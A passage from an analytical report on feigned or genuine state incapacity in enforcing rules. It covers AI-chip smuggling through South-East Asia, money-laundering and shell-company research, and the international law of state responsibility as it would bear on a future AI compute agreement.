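In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and accused him of masterminding the scheme. The indictment values the servers sold to the front company at $2.5 billion, but it explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Elsewhere prosecutors say that "most of the servers" went there, so Epoch AI's estimate ranges from half to all of them. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the case became public, which shows that an investigation can run for a long time while outsiders see no enforcement.

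The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and that Nvidia had counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at its sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. They could be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

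The American government has since confirmed that it is investigating Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, when American and Singaporean officials also jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and says it has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

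In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, which bars them from buying sensitive American technology without a licence. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the operator DayOne, which hopes to sell shares in the United States, told lenders within days that it was ending its contract to lease 18 megawatts of capacity to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. The listing is an administrative decision and does not prove a crime, but it led to Megaspeed losing a data centre before any court had heard the evidence.

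### What the transit governments have done

Singapore's government says in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". But it does prosecute people who lie while trading through Singapore, because that is fraud under its own law.

Singapore began investigating in February 2025, after an anonymous tip and, by its own account, without a request from any foreign government. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three officers of the Aperia group told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers bought between November 2023 and February 2025. Each fraud charge, if proven, carries up to twenty years in prison.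 Police have also barred the disposal of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars. A fifth person, charged in November 2026, ran companies that acquired 917 servers from Aperia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

The Megaspeed investigation has gone less well. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, so police needed foreign records to learn whether the companies had lied about the destination. The ministry says that Supermicro gave police little help, and that police asked the American authorities to intervene in July 2025 and repeatedly from September but have received little since. In February 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role,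 returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Six other people remain under investigation, and none has been in Singapore since it began.

Returning the passport could be seen as lax enforcement or as what a court would have required. But the ministry was unusually specific when it said its means were limited. It named the company that withheld information, the American agencies that police approached and the date of a meeting. If any of this were false, the United States could show it from its own files, so a government feigning incapacity would be unwise to give such details.

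*Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025) described the Malaysian government as monitoring the trade in Nvidia chips after pressure from Washington. In July 2025, the government began requiring permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. That year it also looked into reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia to develop AI, and said it had found no evidence of illicit trade.

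The large seizures came in 2026. On 5 June customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers in the free-trade zone, declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) values them at 52.9 million ringgit. At the same press conference the airport's customs director announced that vape liquid laced with methamphetamine had been found inside processor casings, which shows that officers looking for chips must also look for other contraband. On 15 October the airport's officers found another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, as Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. Customs attributes both shipments to one syndicate. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*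 (2026) puts the syndicate's total losses over at least five cases at more than 100 million ringgit, or about $25 million.

On 13 November, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed, had re-exported any of its chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry also said it had never cleared either company.

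Prosecutors in the Florida case place Thailand on the route. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* notes that on 16 November the United States announced new licensing requirements for Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Neither account includes the Thai government's side or mentions any Thai seizure or prosecution. This is too little evidence to determine whether the Thai government tolerates the trade or has not noticed it.

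### Incapacity, laxity or no duty

A government that let these chips through may have been unable to stop them, chosen not to, or seen no reason to.

Incapacity partly explains weak enforcement in transit countries. Singapore's police could not compel an American company to hand over its files or question suspects who stayed abroad. Before July 2025, Malaysian customs officers had no permit rule that let them hold a shipment of restricted AI chips. The Malaysian government then created one under the Strategic Trade Act, a law it already had. Once the rule was in force, officers found mislabelled servers in an airport free-trade zone. So Malaysia could have removed at least some of its earlier incapacity when the American controls began.

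The seizures do not establish how hard Malaysia is now trying to stop the smuggling. If the whole gap in the trade figures for 2024–25 was smuggling, the flow was about $1.6 billion a year, and the $25 million seized is between one and two percent of that. The comparison is rough, because the known seizures came later and the smugglers may have changed their routes. Even an honest and well-equipped customs service might catch only a few percent of the chips smuggled in ordinary air freight. Prosecutions would be better evidence. After both seizures, customs said it had called in a Malaysian company to assist the investigation, but announced no charges.

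Malaysia had no relevant rule to enforce until July 2025, so its earlier inaction was not lax enforcement. There is also no good public evidence that officials protected the trade. A motive is plausible, since both countries want data centres and many of the region's cloud companies earn their money from Chinese clients. But it is less clear what Malaysia gains from chips that only spend a night at its airport. If its government is lax, it is more likely to be lax toward companies like Megaspeed, which lease buildings and buy electricity, than toward the syndicate that customs has been pursuing.

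The remaining explanation, that Singapore and Malaysia had no duty to enforce the American controls, accounts for most of what they did before 2025 and much of what Singapore does now. They had no part in writing the controls and received nothing in exchange for enforcing them. Washington has also weakened its case by licensing sales to China of the H200, which is more powerful than the H100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power. A Malaysian minister could fairly ask why his customs officers should search for H100s. Washington would have to answer that the newest chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, are still off limits and make up a growing share of what smugglers carry.

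If this reading is right, the chip trade contains very little feigned incapacity because governments have not needed it. Singapore can truthfully say that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, and this breaches no treaty. If it signed an agreement on AI, it could no longer give that answer, and a government that still wanted the trade would have to find another. Saying "We cannot check every crate" would then be much more useful than it is today. The transit countries' record so far is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave under an agreement.

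The record shows that transit countries respond to pressure. Malaysia's monitoring and its permit rule followed American demands, and its inquiry into Speedmatrix followed a scandal in the American press. This could mean that the government had spare capacity and no reason to use it, or that it was willing all along but had never ranked restricted chips above drugs and unpaid duties.

### Enforcement in the United States

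The United States, which has the strongest interest in these controls, has also spent little on enforcing them. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases, and contrasts the value of the chips with the small budget of BIS, the agency that enforces the controls. Congress gave BIS about $191 million a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025 to cover every controlled product and every destination. The servers in the Supermicro indictment were worth thirteen times that annual budget. In 2025 BIS still had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Congress has since raised the agency's budget.

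The United States could afford a much larger Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so the agency's shortage is a political choice and, in the literal sense, manufactured incapacity. But hardly anyone thinks Congress underfunded BIS so that chips would reach China. Legislatures underfund agencies out of habit, or because other agencies have more influential supporters. Treaty partners who find an inspectorate in Malaysia with few or no staff should consider these explanations before they infer from its budget that the lax enforcement is deliberate.

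American enforcement has produced results despite the shortage. The two departments report that 17 people have been charged in six investigations since the Trump administration took office, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. But enforcement has also been slow and poorly coordinated with the countries whose help it needs. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, the day of the joint inspection. Singapore's own police had opened a case on the company four months earlier. Prosecutors may have had good reasons for secrecy, including the Supermicro indictment they brought the following March. But during those four months, anyone in Washington who thought Singapore was doing nothing about Megaspeed would have been wrong.

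The November 2026 licensing rule shifts more of the enforcement work to the United States. Exporters will need BIS's approval before they ship the chips to Malaysia or Singapore, while the agency can still refuse the sale. BIS staff will have to review the applications and judge from Washington whether, for example, a cloud company in Johor has the customers it claims.

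## Why some financial centres enforce their rules weakly

Singapore and Malaysia never promised to enforce the American chip controls, so money laundering rules are better evidence of how governments treat rules they have accepted. More than 180 countries have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and evaluates how well countries apply them. A government that has endorsed these standards cannot dismiss a complaint about its enforcement as another country's concern, even though the standards are not a treaty.

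One of the standards concerns shell companies, which have a legal identity but no staff or trade of their own. A shell company can hold a bank account or own a house, and most exist for lawful reasons. Criminals use the ones that nobody can trace to a beneficial owner, the person who really controls the company. Governments have therefore promised that their authorities will be able to find out quickly who that person is.

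### Income now, harm elsewhere

In an invented example, a corrupt official moves $10 million to a foreign financial centre and spends half of it on a villa there. The centre's company registry collects $1,000, an agent charges $4,000 to set up and run a shell company, and a bank earns $50,000 a year on the remaining money. A 4% tax on the villa sale brings in $200,000. The centre earns $255,000 in the first year, roughly a fortieth of what the official's country has lost.

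When an official tries to move stolen money to a financial centre, the official's country could in principle pay the centre more to refuse the money than it would earn by accepting it, and both would gain. But the country's government seldom knows about the money, and the official may be one of its ministers.

The centre also has an innocent reason to enforce its rules weakly. If it demands notarised papers from every customer, it will lose some honest ones who dislike the delay or want to hide a purchase from competitors. Lawful customers far outnumber criminals, so their fees may matter more to the finance ministry. A government can therefore want light checks without wanting the dirty money they let in.

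Financial centres earn income from weak enforcement long before they face any penalty for it. FATF, for example, published evaluations of the United States ten years apart, in 2016 and 2026. A finance minister can collect years of fees and leave office before foreign evaluators report on the weak enforcement that brought them in.

### Good laws left unapplied

A centre can pass every law the evaluators ask for and keep most of this income by applying the laws slowly. Suppose a prosecutor in the official's country asks who owns the villa. The centre's justice ministry has three people to handle such requests, and after five months they send this one back because the translation lacks a stamp. When the prosecutor resubmits it, the registrar can supply only the name of a hired director. The agent who formed the company never asked for a passport, and the regulator fines him $10,000, which he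 earns back from his next three customers. By then the official has sold the villa. Each of these things also happens in countries that are trying hard to enforce their laws, so the prosecutor can't tell whether the two-year delay was deliberate.

Free zones also weaken enforcement. These are districts with their own business rules and often their own company registrar, which depends on fees. A registrar that asks more questions than its neighbours loses customers to them. If a country has dozens of zones, its justice ministry can truthfully tell a foreign prosecutor that it has no central record of who owns what. This is manufactured incapacity if the government keeps the registers separate so that it can give this answer, but most governments create free zones to attract ordinary trade.

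However, a financial centre has good reason not to claim that it is generally unable to enforce its rules. Its business depends on confidence in its courts and regulators, and announcing that it could not police its own banks would frighten honest depositors. It does better to show critics its laws and recent statistics, and to blame delays on a particular understaffed office.

### Shopping for anonymous companies

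If weak enforcement came mainly from incapacity, anonymous companies should be easiest to buy in poor countries. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) posed as customers to test how easy these companies are to buy. They used Google to find 3,773 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients, and sent them 7,466 emails from 21 invented people. Each claimed to be a consultant who wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential.

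One experiment covered 2,051 firms around the world, including 63 American ones, and a separate experiment covered 1,722 firms in the United States. Emails were assigned to firms at random. Some firms got a plain "placebo" version, and others got one with an added detail about the customer, the rules or the payment.

A firm following the international standard would have asked for certified identity documents. Firms did not ask for them in 48% of replies, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. A customer would therefore need four or five replies, on average, to find a firm that asked for none. One provider answered an earlier inquiry by explaining that "no information is taken, so none can be given". Another offered anonymity for an extra $25.

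| What the email added | How firms reacted, compared with the placebo |
|---|---|
| The customer worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country | Fewer replied, and those that did were less likely to demand certified documents |
| The customer might have links to terrorism | Fewer replied and fewer offered an anonymous company, but they also asked for documents less often |
| A statement of the international rules, in some cases with the penalties | No more likely to follow the rules |
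| An offer to pay extra for skipping the checks | Far fewer demanded certified documents |

The surprising result for corruption could arise without any firm relaxing its checks, because careful firms may ignore a suspicious email instead of replying. Suppose that 60 of 100 firms are careful and 40 are not, and that all of them answer the placebo email. Then 60% of the replies ask for documents. If 20 of the careful firms ignore the suspicious email, only 40 of the remaining 80 replies, or 50%, ask for documents. The result for the offer of extra money is harder to explain without a change in firms' standards, and it suggests that many firms knew what they should be doing but were willing not to do it for more money.

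Telling firms about the rules had no effect, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. Sharman (2014) mentions one exception in a summary of the project. American firms did react to a false claim that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforced the ownership rules. They seem to have paid more attention to an agency that could audit them than to an international standard.

The most surprising finding was that firms in tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the rules than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and Britain. Firms in developing countries also did at least as well as those in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports the same ranking for 1,639 firms in 176 countries. It also reports that firms in havens, unlike most, responded when an email invoked international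 law. The two studies share three researchers and a method, so the second adds less evidence than an independent study would.

Findley and colleagues attribute part of this to regulation. Several countries that license and inspect these firms had nearly perfect records, whereas the United States and many others did not regulate them at all. Small havens have also faced the threat for years that larger countries will cut off their banks, while the United States faced no comparable threat. In a haven where company formation pays for schools and roads, that threat could easily outweigh the extra fees from anonymous customers.

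The experiment is strong evidence that rich countries are able to enforce these rules. If a small island can license the firms that sell companies, Britain can too. The experiment is weaker evidence about motives, because it measured what firms did, not what governments intended. A legislature may leave company agents unregulated because it wants their business, because lawyers lobbied against the rules, or because few voters have heard of the problem.

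It also does not clear the havens of lax enforcement. The experiment tested only the first exchange of emails, and some firms might have asked for papers later. More importantly, a foreign prosecutor cannot use the passport copy in an agent's files until the government makes the agent hand it over. Even a haven with strict agents could take three years to answer the prosecutor's request.

Sharman also reports almost no correspondence between a country's official FATF rating on this standard and how firms there behaved. At the time, FATF was still working out how to measure what rules achieve in practice.

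In a later experiment, reported in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) incorporated about a dozen real companies and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies looked linked to corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless.

Findley and colleagues found that all the effects were small. The banks took some notice of risks linked to a customer's country, and the prospect of more revenue hardly swayed them. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), published by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, was harsher, describing banks as continuing to "turn a blind eye". Both descriptions fit a bank that treats a suspicious customer almost like any other.

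The main difference between the banks and the firms that sold companies is that the banks were indifferent to money. Banks have supervisors who can fine them or take away their licence, while many of the firms that sold companies had no supervisor. Supervision may well explain the difference, but a large bank may also not care about the income from one small account.

### The United Arab Emirates

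The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates whose best-known financial centre is Dubai. In 2020 FATF's evaluators found that the UAE prosecuted few money launderers for a centre of its size, especially in Dubai. Companies could register with any of about forty registries, which made their owners hard to identify.

The UAE had passed a new money-laundering law in 2018. After the evaluation, it also required companies to disclose their beneficial owners and set up a central office to direct the reforms. FATF still added the UAE to its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in March 2022. It removed the country in February 2024, after the UAE had increased its investigations and asked other countries for help more often.

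The UAE has kept reporting high levels of activity since then. According to *Abdullah bin Zayed chairs meeting on anti-money laundering, countering financing of terrorism* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, authorities carried out 781 inspections of financial institutions and crypto firms in 2025 and imposed penalties of 384 million dirhams, about $105 million. They also carried out 8,900 inspections of other businesses, including estate agents and gold dealers, and imposed penalties of 160 million dirhams, or less than $5,000 per inspection. That average could mean that fines were light or that most inspections found nothing wrong.

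Requests to the UAE for legal help from other countries rose to 516, but this figure does not show how many the UAE answered. Al Bayan's newspaper report *الإمارات تعزز منظومة النزاهة المالية بمجهودات استثنائية خلال 2025* (2026) puts total confiscations for 2025 at 4.26 billion dirhams, about $1.2 billion. Only 28.3 million dirhams of this, less than one percent, was "foreign". If "foreign" means property taken at the request of other countries, the UAE confiscates far more in cases it brings itself, though those cases may include money stolen abroad.

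FATF and its Middle Eastern counterpart, MENAFATF, were still re-evaluating the UAE in June 2026, and no results seem to be public yet. Meanwhile, the UAE has added new criminal offences, harsher penalties and more duties for companies (Compliance Week, *UAE expands AML/CFT regime with tougher penalties and wider sector reach*, 2026). It also held the 2026 presidency of MENAFATF while that body was helping to evaluate it, according to Middle East Events' *43rd MENAFATF Plenary Meeting Concludes In Abu Dhabi* (2026).

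This record suggests that the UAE's earlier weak enforcement was deliberate. The country is rich and could have hired investigators and paid for a central register long before 2020. Under the threat that came with being listed, it satisfied FATF in less than two years, so it could probably have made many of the same changes earlier at a bearable cost.

But the management school's view that help and time solve most failures to comply can also explain some of the improvement. The reforms began before the listing, and the 2020 evaluation gave officials a detailed account of what to fix. Investigators also need years to learn how to follow money through a chain of companies, however much a ministry spends on them. The federal government may have wanted stricter rules while individual emirates and free zones protected their fees.

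Most likely, the UAE could have enforced its rules but gave enforcement a low priority until the listing made neglect damaging. Nothing in this record suggests that it feigned incapacity in the strict sense, since it has publicly maintained that its system works well. A government that reformed only to get off the list would be expected to relax enforcement once outside pressure ended, but the UAE has not had a period without such pressure in which to test this. The 2025 figures come from the year after its removal, when officials already knew that the next evaluation was coming.

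### The United States

A general lack of means cannot explain the gaps in American rules on company ownership. FATF's evaluation of 1 December 2026 calls the American system "mature and highly capable" and rates it highly or substantially effective on nine of eleven outcomes, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). FATF gave the United States the lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership, as it did in 2016. The other low rating was for supervision outside the financial sector, because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and the firms that sell companies remain largely outside the money-laundering rules.

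American states create most of the country's companies, and some states, notably Delaware, earn a good deal from doing so. State registries generally do not collect the names of beneficial owners. Congress tried to fill the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 over President Trump's veto. From January 2024, the act made companies report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

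Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025, when the Treasury exempted those companies from the rule. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The original rule would have covered about 32 million companies, and the present one applies to an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. The government decided to stop collecting the information from domestic companies even though the 15 million reports show that it was able to.

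The US Treasury was open about its choice to exempt US firms from the ownership reporting rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule "a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners", according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). Foreign governments can object to this decision, but they have no reason to attribute it to a staff shortage.

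Profit only partly explains the lax enforcement in this case. Delaware may gain from secrecy, but much of the harm falls on Americans. *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, warns that drug cartels and fraudsters conceal their ownership of companies to launder money and obtain federal funds. Banks also lost a database they had hoped to use to check their customers, according to Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026). Domestic objections to paperwork and federal databases probably mattered more than any wish to attract foreign money.

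FATF has placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, which is milder than the grey list. It requires the country to report on its progress and gives it three years to complete a list of actions. Good ratings on most other outcomes are a fair reason for this milder treatment, but a threat to cut American banks off from the world would hardly be believable anyway, because so much of world trade is conducted in dollars.

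FinCEN also plans to delete information that US persons have already filed. It has asked the national archives agency for permission to dispose of the exempt companies' reports, and public comments closed on 30 November. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the deletion goes ahead and a foreign prosecutor later asks who owns a Delaware company, FinCEN will often be able to reply truthfully that it has no record. This would be manufactured incapacity, though FinCEN cites privacy and data security as its reasons, and nothing suggests that it wants to hinder foreign police.

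## Private actors as cover and the law of state responsibility

Private traders moved the chips through South-East Asia, and private agents sold the anonymous companies. A government that gains from such business can claim both that it could not stop the violation and that somebody else committed it. The second claim carries weight in international law, because a state is normally responsible only for its own acts.

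### From ordering to not noticing

Suppose an agreement limits the compute that anyone may use to train a single AI model, and a private laboratory exceeds the limit. The laboratory's government may have played a leading part in the violation, a lesser part, or none.

| Tie | What the government did | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | A ministry told the laboratory to carry out the training run | Nothing that helps, so it has to lie |
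| Funding | A ministry paid for the chips and knew roughly what they were for | "We support research and did not choose this experiment" |
| Encouraging | A minister praised bigger models and hinted that inspectors would be busy elsewhere | "We never told anyone to break the rule" |
| Tolerating | The regulator knew about the run and left it alone | "We took no part in it" |
| Failing to notice | Nobody in government looked | "We did not know" |

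The order of the rows is rough, since a government is less involved when it gives a small research grant than when its president urges laboratories to ignore the limit. The last row can also include deliberate ignorance. A regulator may notice nothing because it has too few staff, or because its staff have learned that the minister would rather they did not ask.

Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, proposed a finer, ten-level scale for cyberattacks. At level 2 a government prohibits the attacks but cannot stop them, and at level 3 it knows about them and chooses to ignore them. A government that feigns incapacity is at level 3 and claims to be at level 2. The think tank interface counts operations as state-backed only from level 4, encouragement, so it leaves out those that governments merely ignore. Healey thought policymakers need to know who is to blame more than who carried out the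 attack, and that they should hold countries responsible for major attacks launched from their territory.

### What an unconvincing denial is worth

In 1948 the US National Security Council set out the classic form of plausible deniability, defining covert operations as ones for which the government could "plausibly disclaim" responsibility. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that many of these operations were never secret from their targets. When Britain ran one against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent its organisers a Christmas card. Cormac and Aldrich therefore distinguish whether others can tell that a state is involved from whether the state admits it, which the older definition did not.

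They find that refusing to admit an act has uses even when hardly anyone believes the denial. It allows both sides to avoid a confrontation that neither wants. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis. A denial also slows alliances such as NATO, whose members may disagree about how much evidence they need before responding, and the damage may be done by the time they are ready.

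Both uses would carry over to an AI agreement. A partner that is eager for the agreement to survive can pretend to accept the excuse, and one that fears a trade dispute can ask for another report. If a training run takes four months and the partners argue for five, the model will be finished before they decide anything. Other advantages of covert action would not carry over. Governments often want the target of an operation to guess who was behind it so that the target feels threatened, but a government that lets a laboratory cheat gains nothing from being suspected.

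*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) tested how much an implausible denial restrains the victim. The 735 participants, all cadets at the US Military Academy, read about a hypothetical attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians, and then said how the United States should respond. When the attacker was the Iranian army, 27% of the cadets chose a physical strike on Iran. When it was an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read this version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong.

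So the sponsor escaped most of the punishment without creating much doubt. The cadets may have thought that the people who carried out the attack were the right ones to hit, which would be just as useful to a sponsor. But Sukin and Hedgecock also found that cadets were more likely to choose a response a step above the original attack when that attack was deniable, for example by answering a cyberattack with physical force. The design explains some of this, because a mild attack leaves more room for a stronger response, though the choices did differ from what chance would produce. Unlike real governments, the cadets also had no trade or alliance to protect.

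*The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (Canfil, 2022) argues that using proxies in cyberspace may no longer benefit states. A Chatham House study of Russia's use of non-state hackers (2026) gives this some support. It reports that companies and agencies now share intelligence about attacks and that governments name the sponsors more often, but that no state has yet tied such a public accusation to a breach of international law. States disagree about what the law forbids in cyberspace, and some want to keep their own freedom to hack. Sponsors are therefore less anonymous than before but still have most of their legal protection. An AI laboratory with a large data centre is less anonymous than a hacker because it has a fixed location and uses a lot of electricity, so its government would mainly have to deny its own involvement.

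### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later ran the state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Workshops in Malaysia and other countries made the parts, and traders shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, was diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts on board.

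On 4 February 2004 Khan appeared on Pakistani television, took full responsibility and said the government had never authorised what he did. Musharraf, by then president, pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest for five years and refused to let American officials or UN inspectors question him in person, though it passed on some of his answers. Khan later withdrew the confession. In 2008 he said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, which the government denied.

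What Pakistani officials knew probably differed from one customer to the next. The sales to Libya look mostly like a private business. Former American officials have said that Pakistan's army chief talked to them around 1990 about sharing nuclear technology with Iran, but he denied it. Official involvement is easiest to suspect in the sales to North Korea, because Pakistan's government was buying missiles from that country in the same years. Pakistan says it paid cash for the missiles. None of this proves that any government ordered the sales, and the people who could settle the question have strong reasons not to disclose what they know.

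It is harder to believe that Pakistan could not have stopped Khan. Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that he had grown suspicious of him and removed him from the laboratory in 2001. A government able to do that could also have investigated his travel and bank accounts, but the network went on supplying Libya for two more years. The risk of acting would have been mainly political, since Khan was a national hero, and one can argue about whether a military ruler with many enemies could have accepted it. In any case, Pakistan blamed a rogue official rather than pleading a lack of means. That excuse protects the leadership but damages the state's reputation for controlling its own nuclear programme.

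The Bush administration accepted this account in public. It wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and in June 2004 it named the country a major non-NATO ally. The United States sanctioned Khan and several associates in 2009 but not the government that had employed him. Courts in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa convicted some of his suppliers.

Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, so even a full admission would not have shown that it breached the treaty. The UN Security Council dealt with this problem on 28 April 2004 in Resolution 1540, which binds every state regardless of treaty membership. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such actors, guard sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. The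 resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which matches Pakistan's description of Khan. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution.

Under this arrangement, a government with no export law is in breach whether or not it approved of a smuggler, so nobody has to establish that it did. The resolution also recognises that some states will need help and invites others to provide it. Pakistan passed an export control law within months. Malaysia followed in 2010 with the Strategic Trade Act, which it now uses for AI chips. Enforcement is the weak point, as it was in the financial centres. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" laws but does not define how effective they must be, and the committee that collects states' reports has no power to punish anyone.

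### When a private act counts as the state's

Attribution, in law, means treating an act as the act of a state. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but Brazil notes in a 2021 statement, collected by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, that states and courts have consistently recognised some of them as customary law. Customary law grows out of what states do and accept as binding. To hold a state responsible, a claimant has to show that the act was the state's and that it broke one of the state's obligations.

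Article 4 covers the organs of a state, such as ministries, armies and police forces. A state's own law normally determines which bodies are its organs, but a body outside the official structure can also count if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy. As Chatham House points out, a company that hacks under a government contract might qualify, though this would depend on the contract and be hard to prove. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what an organ does in its official capacity, even when the organ exceeds its powers or disobeys orders. The claim that Khan had no authorisation would therefore have been a poor legal defence for anything he did as head of a state laboratory. Pakistan would have had to argue that he acted as a private businessman.

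Article 5 extends this to private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company running a prison. They too must be acting in that capacity at the time.

Most disputes about private violators depend on Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The Court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts, which would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States still lost much of the case, because its own officials and agents had armed the rebels and mined Nicaragua's harbours.

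The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court declined to adopt it for state responsibility. Some writers want a lower threshold for cyberattacks, because hackers can buy their tools cheaply and do not depend on a state for them, as rebels once did for weapons. Chatham House expects that any such change would take years, even if the states that benefit from the present rule did not resist it. Under that rule, a violation does not count as a government's own act just because the government funds the violator, encourages it from a distance or knowingly ignores what it does.

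A state can also become responsible for a private act after it happens. Article 11 applies when the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own, and praise alone is not enough. The leading example is the *Tehran hostages* case (1980). Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and the Court did not find that they were acting for the state at that point. Two weeks later Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, declared that the occupation would continue and the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the deposed Shah. The Court held that from then on the occupation was an act of the Iranian state.

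Iran was also in breach during the first two weeks, for a different reason. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), the Court found that Iran had failed to protect the embassy when it had both the knowledge and the capacity to act. The Court had good evidence of capacity, because Iranian police had quickly and effectively protected the same embassy from a large crowd three days before the seizure.

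### The duty to take reasonable steps

The second ground is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. It is an obligation of conduct rather than of result, so a government that makes a proper effort fulfils it even if the harm still occurs. Courts have differed on how far a state's means affect what counts as proper effort.

Albania's means hardly mattered in *Corfu Channel* (1949), because any coastal state can warn ships about mines. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors, and nobody proved who laid them. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm the rights of other states. It added that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but that a foreign victim who cannot collect evidence there may rely more freely on inference. Because Albania kept a close watch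 on the channel, the Court concluded that it must have known about the mines. Albania could have warned the ships but did nothing.

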